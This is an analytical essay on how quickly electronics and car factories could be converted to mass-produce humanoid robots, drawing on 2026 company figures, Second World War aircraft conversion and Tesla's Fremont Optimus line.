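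Announced capacity is far ahead of deliveries. Lens says its new campus in Yong'an can make a combined total of 500,000 robots "and other AI hardware", while Counterpoint projects shipments of only about 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* cites much higher figures from China's industry ministry, which says Chinese output passed 40,000 in the first half of the year and will exceed 100,000 by the end of it. Even 100,000 humanoids would fill only a fifth of the capacity Lens claims for its campus. The ministry's half-year figure is about twice Counterpoint's, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count than either, 19,100. The ministry counts output instead of shipments, and may include kinds of robot that the market researchers leave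 out.

Lens gave investors no unit count for 2026, but its accounts allow a rough check. The segment that includes robots brought in 534 million yuan (about $79 million) in the first half, or 1.85% of the company's revenue. If all of that came from complete humanoids sold at $35,000 each, which is Bank of America's estimate of the cost of the parts alone, Lens sold fewer than 2,300. The true number could be higher if customers supply the expensive parts and pay Lens only for assembly, or lower because Lens also sells joints and hands separately.

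The segment is growing more slowly than the market. Its revenue rose 47% in the first half of 2026, while worldwide humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled. It had risen 128% in the first half of 2025, according to Alvinology's *Lens Technology 2025 Mid-Term Performance Report* (2025). Lens had expected its humanoid business to double in 2026 and still predicts faster growth in the second half. The segment's gross margin was 7.5%, less than half the company's average, so Lens has little reason yet to switch busy phone production lines to robots. But it may have idle lines, since its revenue from phones and computers fell by 18%, partly because it had less assembly work.

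Luxshare would earn little from 3,000 humanoids compared with its main business. At $35,000 each, they would bring in about 0.7 billion yuan, while consumer electronics brought in 122 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 alone. In its August outlook, Luxshare described its plans for consumer electronics, data centres and car electronics but didn't mention humanoids (Luxshare Precision, 2026).

Foxconn has been cautious about humanoids. In July 2026 it bought a $9 million stake in a listed shell company linked to Agility Robotics (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn deepens humanoid robotics bet with US$9 million stake in Agility-linked SPAC*). The sum is tiny for a company of Foxconn's size, and it is an investment rather than a production order. At Foxconn's technology day in November, robots got less coverage than in 2025, and the company emphasized industrial and medical machines instead of humanoids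 (Liao, 2026, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*).

Specialist robot makers have a similar gap between capacity and sales. UBTech aims for a capacity of 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* reports that the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year. Sales are probably limited more by what the robots can do than by how many the factories can make. Electronics companies have shown they can start assembling humanoids and reach thousands of units, but a claim of 500,000 will remain untested until someone orders that many.

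### Which parts of a robot suit an electronics plant

Of the things electronics plants already make, circuit boards would be the easiest to produce for robots. Machines print solder onto a bare board, place the components, heat the board to melt the solder and inspect the joints with cameras. Much of this equipment works the same way whether the board goes into a phone or a robot. The Economist describes a Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, that makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers and produces about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. These products are similar to the motion controllers in a humanoid robot.

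Electronics plants can also make cameras, battery packs and wiring for robots, and do the electrical testing. Lens is using its experience with camera modules, displays and audio parts to develop robot heads. It also has one of the world's largest fleets of computer-controlled cutting machines, which shape metal phone frames and could cut a robot's lighter housings.

Robot hands are a promising product for electronics plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand. The more dexterity robot makers want, the more of the work resembles electronics assembly, although the plants would still need a supply of tiny gears for the fingers.

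A robot's hips and knees are much less like anything in a phone. A robot that takes one step a second for eight hours a day puts its weight on each leg about 5 million times a year. Metal can crack under repeated loads far smaller than the load that would break it at once, so the gears need hardened steel, accurate grinding and good lubrication, and the maker has to run long tests on sample joints to see whether they last. Large structural castings need furnaces and heavy machines that a phone assembly hall doesn't have.

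Lens has an automated line for joint modules and has delivered them in bulk. But a company can assemble a joint from purchased gears and bearings without being able to make the gears. Car suppliers, which already make transmissions and suspension parts, are better placed to make the heavy joints.

For this reason, the 24 million robots from phone plants should not be added to the total from car plants. If electronics companies made the heads, hands and boards while car companies made the legs and did the final assembly, both would be working on the same robots. Electronics plants would then mostly increase the supply of certain parts, which would raise output only if a shortage of those parts was limiting it.

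### Why people still do much of the assembly

Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by The Economist. In electronics, machines make the boards, but people do much of the final assembly. They thread ribbon cables through narrow gaps, press connectors together, peel films off adhesives and drive tiny screws. A cable bends a little differently each time, so a machine needs precise positioning or good sensing to handle it, while a person adjusts by sight and touch.

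Phone makers also have economic reasons to use workers rather than machines. A machine built for one step of one model may have only a year or two to pay for itself before the design changes. Demand peaks around product launches, and a manufacturer can hire workers only for the peak, but it pays for a machine all year.

Electronics plants are easier to convert than car plants in one respect, because they depend on hand labour. Workers can move from phones to robot hands once they have new fixtures, instructions and some training, while a welding line built for car bodies has to be removed or rebuilt. But much of an electronics plant's capacity is its workforce, so a company that wants to build robots without making fewer phones has to recruit. Output also grows roughly in line with the number of workers, unless the company simplifies the design or automates more steps.

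Humanoids could eventually do this work themselves, and a few have started. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot has placed groups of its robots on consumer electronics lines through a partnership with Longcheer, a contract manufacturer of phones. But UBTech said in January 2026 that its latest robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. That could be enough for some jobs, since a robot working at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day would match one eight-hour shift. It would also have to handle cables and connectors reliably. Until robots can do that, converting a large phone plant mostly means retraining tens of thousands of people.

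## Wartime conversion as the precedent

Even if the car industry has the capacity to build hundreds of millions of robots a year, its plants may take a long time to convert. The usual evidence that they could convert in a few years is the record of American industry in the Second World War. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, American output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to more than 96,000 in 1944. Carmakers built more than half of the engines. But much of this output came from new factories, and the carmakers converted their own plants on a large scale only after the government stopped them from making cars.

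### What the carmakers converted and what the government built

Before the war, American aircraft companies built planes largely by hand, and an order for fifty counted as large. When President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, carmakers were the obvious source of extra capacity. However, neither industry wanted carmakers to build planes. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, aircraft companies feared new competitors, while carmakers were having their best years since 1929 and expected planes to bring more trouble and less profit than cars.

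The carmakers that did accept aircraft contracts mostly wanted new plants. Packard converted an unused factory in Detroit to make Rolls-Royce engines, but Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine plants. No company would weaken its position in the car market by converting its own factories unless its competitors did the same, so the government felt obliged to provide new buildings and tools. Chrysler's tank factory near Detroit was also new, owned by the government and run by Chrysler, according to SlashGear's *War Machines Made In Motor City*. Thorpe's list of the industry's war plants in 1944, in *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950*, marks many of them as new construction.

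The government supplied 89% of the $3.84 billion spent on aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Of the part the Army Air Forces oversaw, 61% went to machinery and equipment and only 35% to buildings. A company that already had a suitable building therefore still faced most of the cost.

At the time, people disagreed about how much of the carmakers' equipment could be reused for war production. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed building 500 fighter planes a day in existing car plants without making fewer cars. In a radio speech that month (Reuther 1940, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*), he said that the industry used only half of its capacity over a year and that the other half could be adapted to make planes. The carmakers replied that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions of any kind, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry put the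 share at 50%. By June 1942, about 66% of the car industry's machine tools were being used for war work.

So the carmakers had been far too pessimistic, but the 66% covers all war work, including army trucks, which needed little conversion. In 1941, motor vehicles and their parts made up more than half of the industry's military output. The figure also measures how many of the old machines were used, not how much of the new product they could make. When Ford prepared to build Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what the job required. A carmaker that switched to robots could likewise use most of its general-purpose machines and still have to wait for the special ones that limit output.

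### How long it took

In May 1941 the government ordered a 20% cut in car production for the model year starting in August, and later agreed with the industry on a 43% cut. Because the government measured the cut against the previous year's output, carmakers used the months before August to stockpile steel and build more cars than ever. Over all of 1941, their military output was worth only a quarter as much as their cars and trucks. After Pearl Harbor, the government halted production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942, and by June the industry had finished most of its conversion.

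Those five months are the best wartime evidence for fast conversion. But many of the companies had already spent more than a year on planning, ordering tools and building, and in June 1942 most of the converted plants were still far from full output. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives these averages for the time it took to reach full production:

| Project | Average time to full production |
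|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, with the first acceptable plane after 18 |
| Switch an aircraft plant to a different type of plane | 28 months |
| Build a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expand an aircraft plant already in production | 21 months |

The 28 months for switching between planes overstates the lost production, because a plant usually kept making the old type while it prepared for the new one. According to the history, conversion was usually faster than new construction, but converting a car engine factory took about as long as building an engine plant from scratch, because the special machinery took as long to make as a new building did. Modern carmakers have retooled assembly plants in well under a year, though usually to make another car.

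Shortages also slowed the work. The Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. By the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed, but aluminium remained scarce until the summer of 1943. Experienced managers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. One study cited in *The Production Record* concluded that the time needed to build up management was among the main limits on the speed of expansion. The shortage of managers is the wartime shortage that AI direction would be most likely to ease.

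Late in the war, the carmakers warned that changing back would be slow as well. According to Time's *AUTOS*, the president of General Motors estimated that by January the company would have only 17% of the machine tools it needed to make cars at half its prewar rate. But the industry returned to cars quickly once the war ended. Carmakers had also underestimated what was possible in 1940, when they had a commercial reason to do so. Today's carmakers' views on conversion may therefore deserve some caution.

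### Willow Run

The most famous wartime factory is Willow Run, near Detroit, where Ford built the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by the aircraft company Consolidated. The Army gave Ford the contract in February 1941, according to Jalopnik's *Ford Once Made A Mile-Long Factory To Build Bombers*. Ford broke ground on former farmland in April, and the first bomber flew from the 3.5-million-square-foot plant in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

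Production then went badly for about a year. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, because every change to the plane meant expensive changes to the line, and the government kept changing the B-24. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. Another problem was that Consolidated's drawings covered only about 80% of the plane and contradicted one another, since the company had relied on skilled workers to fill the gaps. Ford redrew the whole aircraft, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. In September 1943 the Army's procurement officers doubted Ford so much that they suggested the government take over the plant's management.

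By the end of 1943 Ford had delivered about 1,300 complete bombers, or roughly 80 a month. In April 1944, workers built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* gives a slightly lower peak, 428 in August 1944, but both figures are close to one bomber per working hour. Ford planned to reach 650 a month, but the government cut its orders because it now wanted the larger B-29.

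In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, uses Willow Run as his main example of fast industrial change. He attributes the speed to almost unlimited money and government support, talented leaders, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. His figure of three years from the request to a bomber an hour is about right. But Ford built Willow Run on a new site, so it is evidence that a carmaker can learn to make a much more complicated product, and only weak evidence about converting a car factory. Ford took 17 months from breaking ground to the first bomber, and another 19 to reach one an hour. A company that already had a building would still have needed much of those 19 months.

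According to *The Production Record*, Ford was also slower than most aircraft companies to get into production, although it had far more experience of mass production. Its experience with moving assembly lines was less useful until it knew the aircraft it was building.

A better example of conversion is the Eastern Aircraft Division of General Motors, which assembled Navy planes in New Jersey plants that had made cars and car parts before the war. It delivered 13,449 planes, nearly twice as many as Ford, though its planes were much smaller. But Eastern and Ford were the only parts of the car industry to assemble complete planes on a large scale. For aircraft, the rest of the industry made engines, propellers, parts and large sections of planes, so the aircraft companies still did most of the final assembly.

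Willow Run also allows a rough check on Todd's tonnage calculation. In 1944 the plant produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than any other in the country, or 12 kilograms per square foot. At 0.1 vehicles per square foot, the density that Denain and Rivière use, a modern car plant makes about 150 kilograms of car per square foot each year. By that measure, Willow Run had a conversion efficiency of 8%, far below Todd's 50%. With 80-kilogram robots, 12 kilograms per square foot would mean 0.15 robots per square foot, which is between the estimate from Denain and Rivière and 1X's target. The comparison is crude, because airframe weight leaves out the engines and a bomber's wings take up a lot of floor, but it is based on a real case of a carmaker mass-producing something intricate.

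### How fast output grew

In a comment on Todd's estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo made what he called wild guesses about how fast robot production could grow if people ran everything and treated humanoids as the key to winning a war. After a brief look at the data, he thought combat plane production had risen tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. From this he inferred that humanoid output might grow about tenfold a year for a couple of years, and he suggested it could go from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years.

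These steps would not bring output to a billion. Two years of tenfold growth would take it from 10,000 to 1 million, and three years of doubling would then take it to 8 million. To reach a billion, output would have to grow tenfold in all five years. Todd replied that this sounded like a lot and that wartime production had not quite achieved it.

The figures in *The Production Record* show how far short it fell. The number in brackets is the annual production multiplier, the year's output divided by the previous year's.

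| Year | All US military aircraft | Combat aircraft | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2,986 | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 (3.2) | 9,258 (3.1) | 313 (5.1) |
| 1942 | 47,836 (2.5) | 24,864 (2.7) | 2,576 (8.2) |
| 1943 | 85,898 (1.8) | 54,077 (2.2) | 9,485 (3.7) |
| 1944 | 96,318 (1.1) | 74,135 (1.4) | 16,045 (1.7) |

Kokotajlo was roughly right about the beginning, since output of combat planes rose eightfold in two years. But output didn't grow tenfold in a single year in any of these categories. Heavy bombers came closest in 1942, after only 313 were built the year before. Over the four years, heavy bomber output grew 263-fold, or about fourfold a year. Growing tenfold a year for five years would multiply output by 100,000.

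Counting planes somewhat understates the growth in output, because planes got bigger. Measured by airframe weight, output grew 45-fold between 1940 and 1944. The slow growth in 1944 is poor evidence of a physical limit, because by then the country had more factory capacity than it needed and the military was cutting its programmes. But growth had already slowed in 1943, when the military still wanted more planes than it was getting.

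Denain and Rivière compared several cases in which sudden demand forced manufacturers to make more of a complicated product. They estimated the annual multiplier before and after each shock. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
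| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They infer from the cases they consider most comparable that a demand shock raises the annual multiplier on output by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If output had been growing by half each year, a multiplier of 1.5, a similar shock would raise the multiplier to between 2.1 and 3.3. They also think producers can keep up the faster pace for years if demand lasts.

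The range covers four of the six cases. It leaves out synthetic rubber, which grew far faster, and drones, which appear to have accelerated least. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and even with huge government spending the industry took four years to build. The result for drones is surprising because production for the war in Ukraine rose from small workshops to more than 2 million a year, but the worldwide figure may include many drones unrelated to the war.

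The fighter figure also seems to apply only to the early part of the war. According to *The Production Record*, fighter output grew 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944, all below the 2.8 in the table. If the multiplier falls as output grows, applying one acceleration factor for several years will overestimate growth in the later years.

The growth rate to which the factor applies is a larger uncertainty. Humanoid output has recently been growing about fourfold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 would give growth of 5.6 to 8.8 times a year, not far from Kokotajlo's tenfold. Denain and Rivière instead assume that humanoid growth slows before the shock, because they think the present rate is an anomaly of a tiny industry. The historical cases support their caution, because most of the highest multipliers come from products that manufacturers had hardly made before.

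### How robots compare with bombers

In several ways, switching to robots should be easier for a carmaker than switching to aircraft was. A B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting its engines, instruments and rivets, while a car of the time had around 5,000. Even engines, the aircraft part closest to carmakers' usual work, were much harder to make. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod took 93 machining operations against the Cadillac's 25, its crankshaft took 80 against 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. A modern car is far more complicated than a 1940 Cadillac, and Musk's figure of 10,000 unique parts for Optimus suggests a much smaller jump than the one from cars to bombers.

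Humanoid robots also have the advantage of being small enough to assemble in any car plant. In October 1940 the Air Corps judged that car factories lacked the floor space and overhead clearance to assemble planes on a large scale without extensive alterations. That was one of the main reasons the government built new assembly plants instead of converting old ones.

The joints pose problems closer to those manufacturers faced in the war. Aircraft engines had to be light, powerful and reliable, so manufacturers had to machine them more finely and inspect them more often. At one Ford engine plant, about 3,000 of the 15,500 workers were inspectors. A robot's reducers and screws need similar machining and inspection. They may also have to last longer, since Todd assumes that a robot works around the clock for three years, or about 26,000 hours, and a wartime bomber flew for a tiny fraction of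 that.

Frequent design changes were a problem for wartime aircraft makers and would be for robot makers too. Eighteen models made up more than 86% of the combat planes that the United States produced, but the military kept altering them as it learned from battle. The Air Corps had hoped to freeze a few designs so that factories could make them in quantity. When it couldn't, it let the factories keep building a standard version and sent finished planes to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Robot makers could change a machine's behaviour through software without touching the production line, which is a large advantage over 1942. But their hardware is also changing quickly, and a company that built a huge line for an early hand design could end up with millions of outdated hands. *Expansion of Aircraft Production* criticises Reuther's plan on similar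 grounds, concluding that mass-producing the fighters available in 1940 might have been disastrous.

The American aircraft industry and the humanoid robot industry both began with small factories, few experienced managers and much work done by hand. The United States built only 2,141 military aircraft in 1939, and the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. However, the aircraft industry had already begun expanding by the time America entered the war. British and French orders in 1939 and 1940 had paid for so much new capacity that they may have brought peak production forward by a year. At the time of Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane, so production through 1942 had to come from older plants that had been expanded. The length of the changeover to robots would therefore depend heavily on what companies had built before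 robots became good enough to replace workers.

### Compulsion and profit

During the war the government banned the competing product, controlled the supply of metals, paid for most of the factories and bought everything they made. Robot production would have to rely on the profit motive unless governments took similar powers. Todd acknowledged in a reply to Kokotajlo that incentives and coordination were probably stronger during the war.

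Without compulsion in 1940 and 1941, carmakers kept their own factories on cars for more than a year after Roosevelt's call because cars were more profitable. Aircraft companies refused to sign contracts after Congress lowered the limit on their profits from 12% to 8% of cost in June 1940. Seven weeks after Congress had provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The companies also feared being left with expensive plants if the emergency ended early. The dispute ended when Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years instead of 16 to 20.

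Profit could be a much stronger motive for building robots than it was for building planes. Todd estimates that a robot could eventually do an hour's work for less than a dollar. A $10,000 robot that worked continuously for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour. He adds roughly the same amount for maintenance and about $0.03 for electricity. The AI might cost up to $10 an hour at first, but he expects efficiency to improve about threefold each year, making this cost negligible within six years. Demand would then be enormous, since a worker in a rich country costs at least ten times as much.

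The estimate doesn't depend much on the maintenance figure. One reader thought it far too low, arguing that a car driven for as many hours as Todd's robot would need maintenance worth 220% of its price. Even if a robot needed that much every year, it would cost only about $3 an hour. The purchase price matters more, because Todd expects it to fall to $10,000 only after production has grown a thousandfold. At his starting price of $100,000, the robot and its maintenance would cost nearly $8 an hour, and the AI could bring the total to almost $18. That is still less than many factory workers in rich countries cost, but only if the robot works as fast as a person and almost without a break. A robot that worked at half speed for 16 hours a day would cost about $43 for each hour of human work it replaced. The low hourly cost is therefore a reason to expect huge demand once production is large,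 but it gives a carmaker less reason to convert its first production line.

Alexander's simpler way to get the factories is to buy them. He pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, and wrote that it could buy Ford "tomorrow". He also thinks investors would eagerly fund a superintelligence and governments would support it for fear of falling behind China. In 1940, conversion was held up by carmakers' fear of losing customers to competitors, which wouldn't concern a buyer of this kind.

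Buying a carmaker would secure only part of what conversion needs. OpenAI would have to pay in shares or raise the money, because a high valuation is not cash. More importantly, it would get the carmaker's plants and staff but not its suppliers, and the United States makes only about a tenth of the world's vehicles. China makes more than a third, and an American AI company is unlikely to get permission to buy up that industry. Chinese companies and the Chinese government could convert those plants themselves, and they might be better placed to do it, since China already makes most of the world's humanoids.

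Continuing demand for cars would also slow conversion, because each plant that switched would give the remaining carmakers a stronger reason to keep making cars. The US government avoided this in 1942 by making all carmakers stop at once. In a market, conversion could start with idle factories, as Reuther wanted, and China now has enough of them for a large first wave. After that, robot makers would have to outbid car buyers for workers, materials and buildings. They probably could, with the profit margins Todd expects.

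Weak demand for early robots may be a bigger obstacle. Todd expects less demand if the first robots are "janky", although warehouses could still use them. A government at war will buy a mediocre plane if nothing better is available, but a factory owner can keep the existing workers. Before the war, the War Department partly addressed uncertain demand by placing small "educational orders", so that companies could learn to make an unfamiliar weapon before anyone needed it in quantity. Congress didn't authorise the programme until 1938, and the Air Corps got most of its share only in 1941. Carmakers that run small humanoid lines today are gaining the same kind of experience at their own expense.

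Finally, workers would have less reason to cooperate. In 1940 Reuther, a leader of the carworkers' union, campaigned for faster conversion because it would give members more work, while the companies resisted. Carworkers asked to help convert a plant to humanoids would be building machines meant to replace people like them. Unions could strike or demand guarantees, and politicians could restrict the robots' use if the public turned against them. During the war, the Army could take over a plant when a strike stopped production, but a robot maker would have to offer its workers something. With large enough margins, it could pay them well for the few years it still needed them.

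## How long it takes to retool a car plant

American carmakers converted their plants in five months in 1942, but they had prepared long beforehand and were slow to reach full output afterward. A carmaker that switches to robots today also has to prepare, stop the plant to change the equipment, and then gradually raise output. Published conversion times often cover only the stoppage. At Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, less than six months passed between the last car and the first robots from the new line, but Tesla expects to take at least another year to reach the planned volume.

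### The steps of a conversion

A conversion starts with a design freeze, the date after which engineers can't change the product without formal approval. The freeze matters because many tools fit only one part. If a robot's forearm becomes two millimetres wider after the freeze, the company may have to recut the mould for its cover, rebuild the fixture that holds it during assembly and reprogram the machine that drives in its screws. Companies often save time by freezing the simple parts early and the difficult ones later, but a late change to one part can force changes to others.

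Engineers then divide the assembly work among stations and order the equipment. Standard screwdriving robots are quick to buy, but a mould for a plastic cover typically takes two to four months to make. A custom assembly machine or precision grinder can take six months to more than a year. The maker usually runs a new machine in its own workshop before shipping it, because faults are cheaper to fix there.

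The planned volume determines how much equipment the plant needs. Tesla's eventual target is 20,000 robots a week, which would require a plant running nonstop to finish one every 30 seconds. At that rate, the plant would need 120 test stands if each robot spent an hour on one, and 1,200 if each spent ten hours.

All of this can happen while the plant is still making cars. Car production ends when crews start to remove the old line. They drain and disconnect the machines, take down overhead conveyors and fill or cover the pits under the old equipment. Then they bolt the new machines to the floor, align them and connect power, compressed air and data. Technicians run each machine empty, then with parts, and finally with the machines next to it.

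Next, workers build trial robots with the production tools. A part that fitted in the prototype workshop, where a technician could file it by hand, may not fit when a machine has to install it. Engineers measure the trial robots, take some apart and run others until they fail. Durability tests are hard to speed up, and 5,000 hours of continuous running takes seven months. Engineers can test hundreds of joints at once or run them under extra load, but overloading can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and the tests can miss failures that develop slowly.

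Output then follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and levelling off near full capacity. The start is slow because a complicated product can go wrong in many ways. If a robot has 10,000 parts and each part has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, 63% of the robots will have at least one faulty part. With a tenth as many faults, the share falls to about 10%. Engineers can find many of these faults only once the line is running and building robots in quantity.

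### What a robot maker can keep

A robot maker could keep a car plant's building, power supply and loading docks. The paint shop usually uses more energy than any other part of the plant, so closing it would free a lot of power for robot production. The site already has permission for heavy industry, and without a paint shop it would probably stay well within its limits on air pollution and wastewater. The company would still need permits for structural and electrical work.

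Some of the final assembly equipment is reusable too, including conveyors, lifting aids, parts carts, electric screwdrivers that record the torque on each screw, and software that tracks every unit through the plant. Most fixtures and grippers have to change. The workers could stay, but they would need to learn to handle smaller and more delicate parts.

A robot maker hardly needs the presses, welding lines and paint shop, but they are among the hardest things to remove. A large press stands on deep foundations, and a paint shop is full of tanks, ovens and air ducts. A company in a hurry could leave them in place and build robots only in the assembly hall, but this would reduce output. If assembly took up half of the plant's floor, an estimate of robot output based on floor area would fall by half.

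### Conversion compared with new construction

Denain and Rivière collected times for converting car plants and for building new ones:

| Project | Time |
|---|---|
| Full retooling of a US assembly plant | 6–10 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant, petrol to electric vehicles | 8–10 months |
| New plant in China, with massive demand and unlimited money | 6–9 months |
| New plant in China, usual case | 10–12 months |
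| New plant in most Western countries | 2 years or more |

The two main examples behind these figures are both easier than a first conversion from cars to robots. Ford announced the Louisville project in August 2025 and planned to launch the plant's new electric pickup in 2027, so the 8 to 10 months covers only the stoppage. The plant will also still make vehicles, which need presses, welding and paint. The best-case figure for China relies on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which went from groundbreaking to trial cars in 8 months. But Tesla had already been making the same car, the Model 3, in California for more than a year, so it began with a finished design and suppliers who knew the parts.

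Conversion saves a Western company at least 14 months, and a Chinese company a few months at most. The reason is that preparing the hall and making the tools can happen at the same time. Let *H* be the time needed to get a hall ready, *O* the time to make and deliver the tools, and *I* the time for installation and trial builds. Counting from the design freeze, the first robot then takes

*T* = max(*H*, *O*) + *I*.

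Suppose the tools take 5 months to arrive, and installation and trial builds take another 3. If crews clear an old car hall in 2 months, the plant still has to wait for the tools, so it builds its first robot after 8 months. The total is also 8 months if a Chinese builder puts up a new hall in 5. If a new hall takes 21 months, as it might in the West, the total is 24. These inputs are only illustrative, but they reproduce the published times fairly well. They also fit the wartime finding that converting a car engine factory took about as long as building a new engine plant.

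China's idle car plants would therefore speed up the first robot factories less than their number suggests. Reusing their buildings would still save money, and it might save time if companies needed hundreds of factories at once. According to Denain and Rivière, making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas, each needing about 2,000 people to build. At that rate, making 200 million a year would take 400 plants and 800,000 builders. China's construction industry employs tens of millions of people, so it might be able to build all 400, but probably not as fast as Tesla's Shanghai plant was built.

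### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla's Fremont plant is the most important case so far of a carmaker replacing a car line with a line for humanoid robots. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X, its two oldest models, to make room for its Optimus robot. Tesla planned to start the first robot line before the end of the year, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*.

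Accounts of when production began differ by several months. In September, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had risen about tenfold in recent months. Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter, during small-batch testing, and several hundred a week in August, according to the report's figures cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

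Tesla's quarterly updates put the start later. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), published in April, announced that preparations at Fremont would begin shortly, but another page described the lines as already being installed. In July, Tesla reported that it had removed the car lines, was installing the robot lines and expected to start production soon. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla announced the start of production only on 21 October, when it listed the Fremont line as "Early Ramp".

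Tesla was still removing the car lines or installing the new ones in the second quarter, so the two sets of dates are compatible if the robots made that quarter came from a separate pilot operation. In that case, production on the new line began between July and 21 October, and the robots made in August may have come from its first working sections. According to Lambert, managers were aiming for a continuous automated line by the end of the year, which suggests that people still did many of the steps by hand in August.

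| 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk announces the end of the Model S and Model X | techyes |
| April | Tesla lists the robot line as under construction, with a design capacity of 1 million a year | Tesla |
| April–June | Tesla builds a few dozen robots a week in small-batch tests | Lambert |
| Early May | Tesla makes the last Model S and Model X | Lambert |
| May–June | Crews remove the old line in a reported 46 days | press reports |
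| July | Tesla is installing the robot lines | Tesla |
| August | Output reaches several hundred a week | Lambert |
| 21 October | Tesla announces that production has started | EconoTimes |
| End of December | Target of more than 1,000 a week | Lambert |

At most five and a half months passed between the last car and the start of production on the new line, slightly less than the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière give for an American plant. The conversion took up to nine months from the January announcement, and Tesla had been developing the robot for years before that.

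Tesla also had an easier task than a company that converts a whole plant. Fremont can still make more than 550,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a year, so Tesla didn't have to clear out the whole factory or find a new use for every press and paint oven. It moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X to the robot programme, along with dozens more from the Model Y. It lost few sales from the conversion because battery packs, not assembly lines, were the main limit on how many cars it could make.

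Tesla is much further from its target volume. On the October earnings call, Musk said Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line that could make 1 million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but that reaching this rate would take a year or perhaps longer (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In early December he again put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*), but he didn't say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

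Tesla hasn't published a capacity for the line either. The Optimus entry in its latest update is blank, although Tesla has given capacities for other plants that were still ramping up. Its July update, for example, listed 7 gigawatt-hours a year for a new battery factory in Nevada that was also in "Early Ramp". The 1 million figure is therefore a design goal for now.

### Trouble with hands, alignment and suppliers

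Hands are the hardest part of the robot to make. The Information, as Lambert describes its report, found fragile hands, parts that don't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers that can't maintain quality at higher volumes. It also reports problems with the automated equipment. Misaligned parts are common in early production. A person can shift a part slightly to make it fit, but a machine without good sensing will jam or force it.

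*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla engineer on the October call also named custom gears, which still raise concerns about reliability. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, because a robot's skin doesn't heal. He also wants to be sure the robots don't wear out after a month of use. A month of continuous work is about 700 hours, while the three years Todd assumes in his cost estimate is about 26,000.

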